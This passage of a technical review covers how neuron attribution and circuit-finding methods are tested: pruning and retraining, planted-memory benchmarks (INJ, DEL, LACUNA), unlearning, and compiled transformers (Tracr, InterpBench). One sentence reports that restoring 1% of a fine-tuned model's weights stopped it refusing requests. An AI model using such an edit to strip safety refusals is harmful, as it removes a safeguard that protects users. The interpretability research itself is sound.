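Researchers who prune networks have run the largest retraining experiments. They delete the lowest-scoring units and fine-tune the rest, which is a form of keep-and-retrain. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared six rankings with random choice in *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), using VGG-16, which was 69% accurate on ImageNet before pruning. They removed the same share of filters from every layer, working backwards from the last and fine-tuning after each layer. The table shows four of the results. For the final column, they fine-tuned the pruned network on the full training set instead of a tenth of it.

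| How they chose the filters to keep | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Size of weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Size of gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Choosing filters by weight size was the only method that consistently beat choosing them at random, and its lead shrank to 0.6 points with the full data. Keeping the filters with the largest gradients was worse than keeping random ones, even when Mittal and colleagues needed the network for only 52 classes and computed the gradients on images of those classes.

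They attribute the recovery to plasticity, the network's ability to reorganise after damage. However, even before fine-tuning, removing filters at random did no more harm than removing the lowest-ranked ones, except in the first four layers. Some of the rankings may therefore have been poor. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if the top-ranked filters were missing. A network with many spare filters can recover from losing either the bottom-ranked half or a random half.

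Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, also discarded the surviving weights. They trained the pruned design from random starting weights and found that it usually matched or beat the fine-tuned network. For one pruned ResNet-34, another image classifier, accuracy was 72.9% from scratch and 72.3% after fine-tuning. They concluded that the supposedly important weights were typically not useful to the smaller network.

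*Dynamical Isometry*, a 2021 reply, found the opposite after changing the fine-tuning schedule. The 72.3% came from 20 epochs, or passes through the data, at a small fixed learning rate. With 90 epochs and a decaying rate, the fine-tuned network beat the one trained from scratch. Whether units appear to matter after retraining can therefore depend on the training schedule.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, repeated the comparison on language models. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its parameters with each of six methods, and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion tokens. All of the pruned models beat models of the same design trained from scratch on only those 50 billion tokens. One method, which keeps the channels with the largest activations, averaged 66.3% on eight benchmarks, against 59.9% for training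 from scratch. But training from scratch on all 250 billion tokens reached 67.5%. Of the four methods that remove whole components, two produced models that scored below those trained from scratch for longer, and two produced models that scored above them by 1.4 points or less. The pruned models benefited from what their surviving components had learned, but longer training from scratch could provide most of the same benefit.

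*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) tests rankings against each other, which these comparisons with training from scratch do not, for individual weights in language models. Without any adjustment after pruning, elaborate criteria did much better than removing the smallest weights. When the remaining weights could adapt, the gaps shrank, and they disappeared as models got larger. An advantage in an ablation test may therefore not last through retraining, though this study removed single weights rather than whole units.

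A ranking can stay much the same after retraining even if other units would have worked as well. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) removes half of the 256 channels in a model of atoms and retrains it. Among the 128 remaining channels, importance scores from before and after retraining had a rank correlation of 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 channels stayed in the top 16, compared with two expected by chance. But the retrained model started with those channels' weights, so it was likely to keep relying on them. The result also doesn't show whether the model would have done as well with the 128 deleted channels instead.

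Full remove-and-retrain comparisons of neuron attribution methods are scarce. Pruning studies usually delete the lowest-ranked units, and few evaluate scores such as conductance or DeepLIFT. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) came close to a full comparison in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, using language models specialised for mathematics and code. They ranked MLP neurons by how much more active they were on the model's speciality than on general questions and dialogue. Removing the top 10% eliminated the speciality, while removing the bottom 35% lowered the larger mathematics model's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.9%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 73.8%. They report fine-tuning only for models that had lost low-ranked neurons, so it is unknown whether the models could have relearned their specialities without the top 10%, or how their recovery would compare with recovery from random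 removal.

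## Planting information in chosen neurons

Retraining cannot show which units the original network relied on. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting new information in neurons they had chosen in advance, then counting how many of those neurons each attribution method found. They named this benchmark INJ, for injection, and paired it with DEL, which deletes text that a model memorised in pretraining.

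### How INJ works

The new information comes from 156 sentences, each defining something too recent for the models' training data. The models are two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues take a fresh copy of the model and follow these steps:

1. Pick 1% or 0.1% of the MLP output vectors $v_i$ at random from all layers. Each vector belongs to one neuron.
2. Freeze all other weights, including those that determine how active each neuron is.
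3. Train the chosen vectors on the sentence, with the ordinary next-word loss, until the loss falls below 0.05. The model then typically gives each correct token a probability of about 95%.
4. Score every neuron with an attribution method and select the top $k$% in each layer.
5. Calculate recall, the share of the injected neurons that the selection contains.

If $\Gamma$ is the set of injected neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ the selection, then

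$$\text{Recall at }k\% = \frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

The largest model, Pythia-6.9B, has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 524,288 in all. Injecting information into 1% of them makes $|\Gamma|$ about 5,243. The top 1% of a ranking contains the same number, or about 164 per layer. Slimming, one of the two learned masks, has an average recall of 39.9%, which in this model would mean finding about 2,092 of the 5,243 injected neurons. A random selection would find only about 52, for a recall of 1%.

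High recall is easier to reach at larger values of $k$ because recall doesn't count false positives. The top 5% contains about 26,214 neurons, and Slimming's recall there rises to 66.5%, or about 3,487 injected neurons. The other 87% of the selected neurons are false positives.

Taking the same number of neurons from every layer also limits recall, because the injected neurons are spread unevenly across layers. In Pythia-6.9B with 1% injected, a perfect ranking would reach only about 97% recall at $k=1$. In the smallest GPT-2 with 0.1% injected, a layer has about three injected neurons on average, and the limit at $k=0.1$ is just under 80%. Ranking all layers together would remove this limit, but Chang and colleagues found that it usually lowers recall, because every method gives larger scores to neurons in the lower layers. For integrated gradients in GPT-2 XL with 0.1% injected, it lowered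 recall at $k=0.1$ from 13.8% to 2.5%.

### What the methods recovered

Chang and colleagues compared five methods: the two learned masks, integrated gradients, activation size and leave-one-out scoring (Zero-Out). The table gives recall in Pythia-6.9B.

| Method | 1% injected, top 1% | 1% injected, top 5% | 0.1% injected, top 0.1% | 0.1% injected, top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slimming | 39.9% | 66.5% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
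| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 76.4% | 46.4% | 82.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| Activation | 7.9% | 27.3% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Zero-Out is missing because it would have taken about 8.5 hours per sequence on this model. Integrated gradients took 43 minutes, Hard Concrete one minute, Slimming 12 seconds and activation 0.3 seconds. In the smaller Pythia model, with 1% injected, Zero-Out's recall at 1% was 10.6%, close to integrated gradients (11.6%) and far below Slimming (37.0%).

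All the methods did much better than chance, and the masks usually led by a wide margin. Their lead nearly disappeared in the smallest GPT-2 with 0.1% injected, where recall at 0.1% was 58.9% for Slimming, 56.4% for Hard Concrete, 54.1% for Zero-Out and 53.5% for integrated gradients. Activation was far behind at 11.1%. In a model with only 36,864 neurons, scoring them one at a time can evidently work about as well as training a mask. Recall in this model barely changed when Chang and colleagues picked different random vectors or roughly doubled the number of sentences.

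### Deleting text learned in pretraining

INJ can't show whether a method finds memories that formed naturally, so DEL uses passages that the models could already recite. Chang and colleagues found 505 for each Pythia model by searching its training data for passages that the model, given the first 32 tokens, could continue almost word for word for the next 48. The training data of GPT-2 XL is not public, so they collected 105 passages for it by hand, including speeches, poems, software licences, mailing addresses and the signs of the zodiac in order.

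For each passage, they rank the neurons, set the top 0.1% or 0.5% in each layer to zero, and measure how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicts correctly. They leave out the bottom layer because damage there harms recitation in general. They also measure accuracy on all the other memorised passages. This accuracy should not change if the method has found neurons specific to the target passage. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for Pythia-6.9B, in percentage points.

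| Method | Target, 0.1% dropped | Others, 0.1% dropped | Target, 0.5% dropped | Others, 0.5% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 2.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation | 11.5 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Hard Concrete erases the most of the target, while integrated gradients does the least damage to other passages. But a method that erases less usually also spares more, so the two are better compared at similar levels of erasure. Dropping 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowers the score on the target by 29.2 points and on the other passages by 3.8. Dropping 0.5% with integrated gradients does similar damage, lowering the scores by 32.3 and 4.9 points. The two are then about equally specific, but Hard Concrete uses a fifth as many neurons. In the same comparison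 on the smaller Pythia model, integrated gradients does better, lowering scores on the other passages by 2.1 points, against 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

When dropping neurons lowers accuracy on passages other than the target, those passages are often related to it. In GPT-2 XL, dropping the neurons that Hard Concrete chose for one mailing address also lowered accuracy on other addresses, and the neurons it chose for the order of the zodiac signs also mattered for the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues point out that this may not be an error in the method, because a model may store related passages in shared neurons. DEL cannot distinguish shared storage from a poor choice of neurons. It also relies on zero ablation, so unusual activations and self-repair can affect its results.

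DEL also shows that these memories are spread across layers. In GPT-2 XL, dropping the top 0.1% of neurons in 47 layers (about 300 neurons) erased more of the target than dropping the same number from a single layer, with both sets chosen by integrated gradients. The exception was a layer near the bottom, where dropping neurons also did a lot of damage to other passages.

### Do the two benchmarks agree?

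Chang and colleagues conclude that INJ and DEL rank the methods the same way, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, followed by Zero-Out and integrated gradients, and then activation. Their results support the gap between the two mask methods and integrated gradients. On INJ, Hard Concrete significantly beat integrated gradients in 23 of 24 comparisons, and Slimming did so in all 24. On DEL, Hard Concrete did so in all six comparisons and Slimming in five.

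The rest of the ranking is less consistent. With 0.1% injected, activation had higher recall than integrated gradients in both Pythia models at every selection size, but across all four models and both injection ratios, it had higher recall in nine of the 24 comparisons. On DEL, activation erased less of the target than integrated gradients in all six comparisons. Of the two masks, Hard Concrete had the higher recall on INJ in 15 cases and Slimming in eight, with one tie.

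Activation may do well on INJ for a reason unrelated to natural memories. Its score depends partly on the length of each neuron's output vector, and the injection changes those vectors. If training lengthens them, their neurons move up the ranking. When fewer vectors are trained, each may have to change more, which would fit activation's better results at 0.1%. But this doesn't explain why activation remained far behind in the smallest GPT-2.

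The agreement also depends on which of DEL's two measures is used. The claim of a consistent order uses only damage to the target passage, because INJ has no measure comparable to damage to other passages. That second measure matters if the aim is to remove one passage and leave the rest alone, and it almost reverses the order in Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of neurons dropped. Integrated gradients does the least damage to other passages, followed by activation, Slimming and Hard Concrete.

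### Why learned masks do well

Chang and colleagues believe that the masks outperform the other methods because they score neurons jointly, while the others score each neuron individually. Leave-one-out scoring can therefore miss two neurons that can each do the other's job, like those in the toy network. Turning both down would raise the loss, so mask training keeps at least one.

Zero-Out's results support this view. The method measures the effect of each single removal exactly but did not do best on either benchmark, so removing neurons one at a time misses something. The results for integrated gradients fit the explanation less well. Chang and colleagues scale all the neurons in a layer up from zero together, so the method's scores already reflect some interactions within the layer, but it did about as well as Zero-Out.

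Arora and colleagues prove that after one training step, the scores from their own mask method equal, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Any advantage over that score must therefore come from later steps, in which each neuron's weight adjusts to the current weights of all the others. The result does not carry over directly to Slimming or Hard Concrete, which start from different masks and add a penalty for keeping neurons.

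The masks also had other advantages. They were trained on the same loss that the injection minimises, the loss on the target passage. Chang and colleagues also found both masks sensitive to their settings and tuned those settings on a few held-out passages, whereas extra integration steps did not improve integrated gradients. No experiment in the study changes only whether a method judges neurons jointly, so joint judgement remains a plausible but untested explanation.

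### Does the model use every planted vector?

Recall counts every injected neuron as a right answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee that all of them contribute to the memory, and the arithmetic of the MLP suggests that some do not. The gradient that trains a neuron's output vector is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i}=\sum_t h_{i,t}\,g_t$$

where $h_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at the block's output. A neuron that is almost inactive throughout the sentence receives almost no gradient. Even if its vector did change, the change would hardly affect the model's output on that sentence. The vectors are a random sample, taken without regard to activation, so the answer key probably includes some neurons of this kind. A good method should rank them low. If 30% of the injected neurons did nothing, a method that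 put all the useful ones first would have a recall of only about 70%, plus a few lucky hits.

Chang and colleagues try to reduce this problem by injecting fewer vectors, which makes it harder for the model to learn the sentence without using all of them. Every method's recall at the matching selection size was higher with 0.1% injected than with 1%, even though a random selection's recall was ten times lower. This could be because the smaller injected set contained fewer idle neurons. It could also be because the memory is easier to find when fewer vectors carry it, which is the explanation they suggest for the result.

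Research on fine-tuning suggests that the redundancy can be large. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) removes a random share $p$ of the weight changes that fine-tuning made and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to keep their expected total the same. Models performed comparably after losing 90% or even 99% of the changes. Since the removed changes were random, no small set of them can have been essential. Arora and colleagues chose which changes to undo. Restoring 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model refusing requests while preserving its general abilities. Neither result concerns a single sentence stored in a small set of vectors, so the redundancy in INJ may be lower. Undoing random subsets of the injected changes would measure it directly, but Chang and colleagues do not report such a test.

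The answer key can also leave out neurons that matter. The frozen part of the model still supplies the grammar and common phrases that the new sentence uses. A method that ranks neurons in the frozen part highly may be right about what the output depends on, but INJ counts them as errors. Recall therefore measures how well a method finds where training wrote the new information, which is only part of what an attribution ranking should show. Models built from known programs come closer to having a complete answer key, because the experimenter specifies the whole computation.

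### Planted memories and ordinary ones

INJ uses the same loss as pretraining, but it trains the model on one sentence repeatedly, with no other text in between. The model can store that sentence only in randomly scattered neurons.

Training on such narrow data leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject or behaviour, with their originals. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text was often enough to identify the subject. Adding that difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. In a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces, but sometimes made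 the model learn the intended material less well. INJ mixes in no other text, so its planted sentences may be easier to locate than natural memories, and its recall figures may be too high. This is an inference, since the 2025 study did not test neuron rankings or models trained in only a few vectors.

The kind of text memorised also matters. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models on short children's stories and made them memorise 100 items by repeating each one 128 times. The items were ordinary stories in one experiment and stories with random strings of tokens attached in the other. The researchers then used integrated gradients to find the responsible neurons and dropped them. This was highly effective for the random strings but less so for the ordinary stories, and removing the stories harmed the model's general performance more. They argue that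 a model stores natural text partly with the same mechanisms it uses to process language, and they prove that, in a simplified model, gradient descent does not reach a solution that keeps the two apart.

INJ's definitions are natural text, but the injection cannot change the neurons that already process language, only add to what they do. This design rules out the kind of storage that made the ordinary stories hard to remove, so high recall on INJ does not show that a method could handle information stored that way.

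Training the whole model while directing the new information to chosen neurons would be more realistic, but other neurons can come to depend on the chosen ones. Ghosal and colleagues divided each layer's neurons into two groups and let repeated stories update only one group, while all other text updated the other. Dropping the group reserved for repeated stories hurt general performance, even though those neurons had learned only from the stories, and the damage grew with longer training. All the neurons still take part in every prediction, so those that learn from other text adjust to the presence of the reserved ones. INJ avoids this by freezing the rest of the model.

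### LACUNA: planting during continued pretraining

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) accept that risk to plant information on a much larger scale. They want to know whether unlearning methods, which are meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, erase that knowledge from the weights that hold it or only stop the model from stating it.

Boglioni and colleagues reject using an attribution method to find those weights, because treating its top-ranked ones as the truth would make the test circular. If integrated gradients supplied the ground truth, another method's score would measure only how closely it matched integrated gradients. A method with the same errors would score well, and a perfect method would lose points wherever integrated gradients was wrong.

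Attribution can single out neurons that influence an output without storing the information behind it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons in one layer of a different language model. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a fact belonged to a group of 27 that the study had identified as routing signals, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. If these lists had been used as ground truth, other methods would have scored well for finding neurons that together made the correct answer less likely. The study does not show whether the same is true of BERT, the model Dai and colleagues studied.

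LACUNA avoids the circularity by choosing the information's location before training the model on it. Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 fictional people with email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences, and split them into six groups. They assigned each group a different random 5% of the model's weights, excluding the word embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. They then continued pretraining models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of these details and billions of tokens of ordinary text. Training on one group's details could update only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could update all the model's weights.

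The technique is a form of gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced. The model runs normally on every example, but on the backward pass a mask that depends on the example blocks the gradient to some weights. INJ needs no such mask, because it freezes the other weights throughout. Boglioni and colleagues criticise this because it does not balance the injection with general language training. Their own approach needs more weights, and they settled on 5% per group because models with 1% or 2% did not memorise the details well enough to be usable.

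Three of the groups hold information about people the model should forget, and the other three hold information about people it should remember. After running an unlearning method, Boglioni and colleagues score each weight by how far, or in which direction, the method changed it. They then calculate the AUROC, the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from outside them. Chance level is 0.5. If two weights in the forget groups changed by 0.9 and 0.4, and two outside changed by 0.5 and 0.1, the forget-group weight changed more in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

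The table gives results for email addresses in the smaller model. "Tokens recalled" is the share of tokens that the model still predicts correctly for people it should have forgotten.

| Method | AUROC | Tokens recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% |

OracleGrad is a simple unlearning method that is given the true weights and may change only those, so its high AUROC is by design. SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex first choose which parts of the model to edit. All three scored close to chance, even though Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the changes and kept the most favourable one for each method. The pattern was the same for all four kinds of personal detail and in the larger model, where SimNPO's AUROC never exceeded 0.516.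 A method could still suppress recall without singling out the true weights. In the larger model, MemFlex left only 1.6% of the email tokens recalled, the same as OracleGrad, but its AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level.

The oracle's score is also evidence about whether models use every planted weight. If OracleGrad leaves all weights outside the forget groups unchanged, any weight it changes should rank above them by size of change. An AUROC of 0.915 instead of 1 would then mean that at least 17% of the weights in the forget groups did not change.

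These results evaluate the weight changes that unlearning methods make, not neuron rankings. LACUNA has not tested conductance, learned masks or the other attribution methods, and its answer key would not suit them because each group's weights are scattered individually through the model. A neuron with 2,000 output weights would have about 100 in each group, so nearly every neuron would contain weights from every group. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and saw no significant difference in how much the models memorised. A version built with those masks could test neuron rankings under more natural conditions than INJ.

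### Whether the true location helps with erasing

Boglioni and colleagues argue that erasure lasts when it precisely targets the neurons that store the information. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other fictional people and checked whether the deleted details came back. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many more. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licences, even though its AUROC was about 0.515, close to chance.

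Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran a more direct comparison and found no benefit from knowing where the facts were stored. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on facts about fictional authors, and confined the facts they would later try to remove to a random 10% of the MLP output vectors. Then they ran the same unlearning algorithm twice, once on the true vectors and once on a different random 10%. Across four algorithms and two measures of the balance between forgetting and remembering, targeting the true vectors made no significant difference. It made little difference even when they trained the vectors directly to restore each MLP's output from before the model learned the facts.

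The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. LACUNA compares OracleGrad with other algorithms, so its advantage could come from the algorithm as well as the location. Lee and colleagues change only the location but do not test whether the deleted facts can come back. Running OracleGrad on a random set of equally many weights, then applying LACUNA's attack, would show whether using the true location makes erasure last. Until then, successful unlearning is weak evidence that a ranking found the right neurons, since Lee and colleagues got equally good results by training neurons that had never held the facts.

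## Compiled and semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits

Planted information leaves the rest of the model unexplained, and hand-traced circuits are not reliable ground truth either. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 by replacing each component's activation with its activation from another prompt. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP block's activation changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the original study did not cover that block, so it is unclear whether it belongs to the circuit. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a transformer to carry out a known algorithm.

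### Turning a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise instructions act on each position separately, like an MLP block. Select-aggregate instructions choose which positions to read and average a value over them, like an attention head. This program does the task from Miller and colleagues' example, calculating what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

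```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

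1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation separately into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. Convert the result into ordinary weight matrices.

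The compiled model for this program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (tokens, positions and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP block writes `is_x`, the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP block does nothing. The experimenter therefore knows that the program needs one MLP block and one attention head, and which connections they use.

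### What compiled models lack

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations, and no two variables share a dimension. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) traces this separation to RASP's use of discrete categories and all-or-nothing attention. Tracr's models also have no normalisation layers. They cannot represent a component that only makes some next words slightly more or less likely, as many components of language models do.

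Compiled weights are so regular that another network can often recover the program from them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to do this. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers were functionally equivalent to the original program. An attribution method might also do well on compiled models by exploiting this regularity, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

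The Tracr paper tried to make its compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For the fraction program, six dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. A compressed model that sorts numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the compressed model exactly.

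### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer (the low-level model, $\mathcal{M}^L$) to imitate the compiled one (the high-level model, $\mathcal{M}^H$) component by component. A map $\Pi$ assigns each attention head or MLP block $V^H$ in the high-level model to a component of the low-level model.

Their method extends interchange intervention training (IIT). An interchange intervention is another name for counterfactual ablation, here with $b$ as the base input and $s$ as the source of the replacement activation. IIT makes the same swap in both models and penalises any difference between their outputs:

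$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^H,b,s,V^H),\;\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H))\Big)$$

Suppose the base input to the fraction program is "xacx" and the source input is "axxa". Giving the block that computes `is_x` its activations from "axxa" changes the marks to 0, 1, 1, 0, so the compiled model outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new model has to output the same fractions when its assigned MLP block gets its activations from "axxa".

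IIT is flawed because it never swaps the components that have no assigned role. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute $3x+2$ in only one of its three components. Suppose the network sums its components' outputs, which are $3x+2$, $x$ and $-x$. The total is correct, and swapping the first component has the same effect as the matching swap in the program, so the IIT loss is zero. But if the base input is 1, swapping the second component to its value for an input of 4 changes the total from 5 to 8, even though this component should have no effect.

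Strict IIT (SIIT) adds a loss for these cases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\;\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L,b,s,V^L)\Big)$$

Here $V^L$ is a component with no assigned role and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. The model has to keep giving the right answer when such a component gets its activation from another input. In the example, the second and third components would have to stop varying with $x$. A third loss term trains the model to give correct answers without any intervention.

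InterpBench contains 86 models trained with SIIT, 85 of them on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The programs perform tasks such as removing repeated tokens or detecting spam keywords. The models have up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so some heads are idle. Gupta and colleagues trained 16 of the models until every swap of either kind gave the right output on held-out inputs, then used them for their main comparison of methods.

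### Do the labels hold up?

In 11 of the 16 models, swapping any component of the circuit changed the output on every test input. Swapping an idle component almost never changed the output, and the largest effect was 9%, in the model for the fraction program. Mean ablation also separated the circuit from the idle components. However, in one model that copies its input, one circuit component had no effect under either kind of ablation. A method that correctly left this component out would lose points.

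The labels failed a check with zero ablation. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median idle component changed 75% of the outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing a circuit component had no effect, while zeroing one of the idle components changed 10% of the outputs. The strict loss allows this because an idle component can still add a constant that later layers rely on, and zero ablation removes that constant. InterpBench's labels are therefore suitable for testing methods that use a contrasting input or a mean as the reference, but may be wrong for methods that use zero.

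Removing all the idle components together also caused damage. With mean ablation, accuracy fell below 90% in seven of the 14 models that output categories. The other two models output numbers, which Gupta and colleagues count as correct if they are within 0.05 of the target. By this standard, accuracy fell to 52.5% for the bracket model and to zero for the fraction model. The researchers point out that ablating many components at once can produce unusual activations, as it does in ordinary models.

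Another reason may be that some idle components act as backups. The strict loss used to train these 16 models swaps only one idle component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suggest that two idle heads could both duplicate the circuit's work, with a later MLP block ignoring whichever head's output doesn't match. They therefore swap each idle component with a probability of 50%, so several are often swapped together. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for 69 later models, but not for the 16 in the comparison. Anders and Garriga-Alonso also found that some of the early InterpBench tasks did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. The five models they considered most robust include the fraction and bracket models, which did worst when all the idle components were ablated.

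The evidence that these models are realistic is limited. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of one MLP matrix in the SIIT and compiled models with those in an ordinarily trained transformer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran a circuit-finding method on all three kinds of model at various thresholds, mean-ablated whatever it rejected, and measured accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for SIIT models correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinarily trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. But the ordinarily trained models were equally small and did the same single task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists transfer from synthetic benchmarks to naturally trained transformers as an open concern.

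### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by edge-level AUROC, which measures how well a method separates the true circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, ablating each connection and removing it permanently if the effect is below a threshold. Two methods learn masks, one over whole components and the other over connections. Edge attribution patching applies gradient × activation to connections, and the fifth method combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

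The table compares ACDC with each other method. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Mask over components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Mask over connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

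The p-values are smaller than expected from the effect sizes. Gupta and colleagues report using the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which does not account for the methods being run on the same models. With 16 models, that test would give a p-value of about 0.02 for the mask over components and no significant difference for the mask over connections. The published p-values look more like the result of comparing the methods model by model. If so, ACDC usually beat the mask over connections on the same model, but by a small margin compared with the variation between models.

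The mask over components scores only components, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as selected whenever both of its ends were. This rule creates false positives even if the mask is perfect, because two components can both belong to the circuit without the connection between them mattering. ACDC's win over this mask therefore does not show that direct intervention beats learned masks. The mask over connections avoids this problem and nearly matched ACDC.

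Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients made edge attribution patching as good as ACDC. Their test on 16 models found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.099), but that does not establish that they are equally good. The improvement over plain attribution patching is much clearer (p = 0.0006).

Plain attribution patching may have done badly because of how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because training continued until the models were right every time. As in the saturation example, small gradients would hurt gradient × activation more than integrated gradients. The choice of output could have made the problem worse. For models that output categories, the two attribution-patching methods used cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is the predicted probability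 minus 1. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, that gradient is −0.001. The gradient of a difference between two logits, taken with respect to those logits, does not shrink in this way.

A result from MIB fits this explanation. Mueller and colleagues trained their own model to carry out a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench, and used the logit difference as the output. Plain edge attribution patching did much better than chance:

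| Method, with counterfactual ablation | Edge AUROC |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, integrated over activations | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated over inputs | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of components, with integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 |
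| Exact ablation of each connection | 0.28 |

These figures come from a single model. Random scores should average 0.5, but three sets of them averaged 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

Exact ablation came last, although ACDC, which also intervenes directly, did best on InterpBench. Mueller and colleagues ran exact ablation on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that it tests each connection on its own. ACDC tests connections in a network it has already partly pruned, so it can detect a connection whose backup has already been removed. But missing some backups would not by itself explain why exact ablation scored below chance, since a score that low means true connections tended to rank lower than false ones.

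### What the models reveal about single neurons

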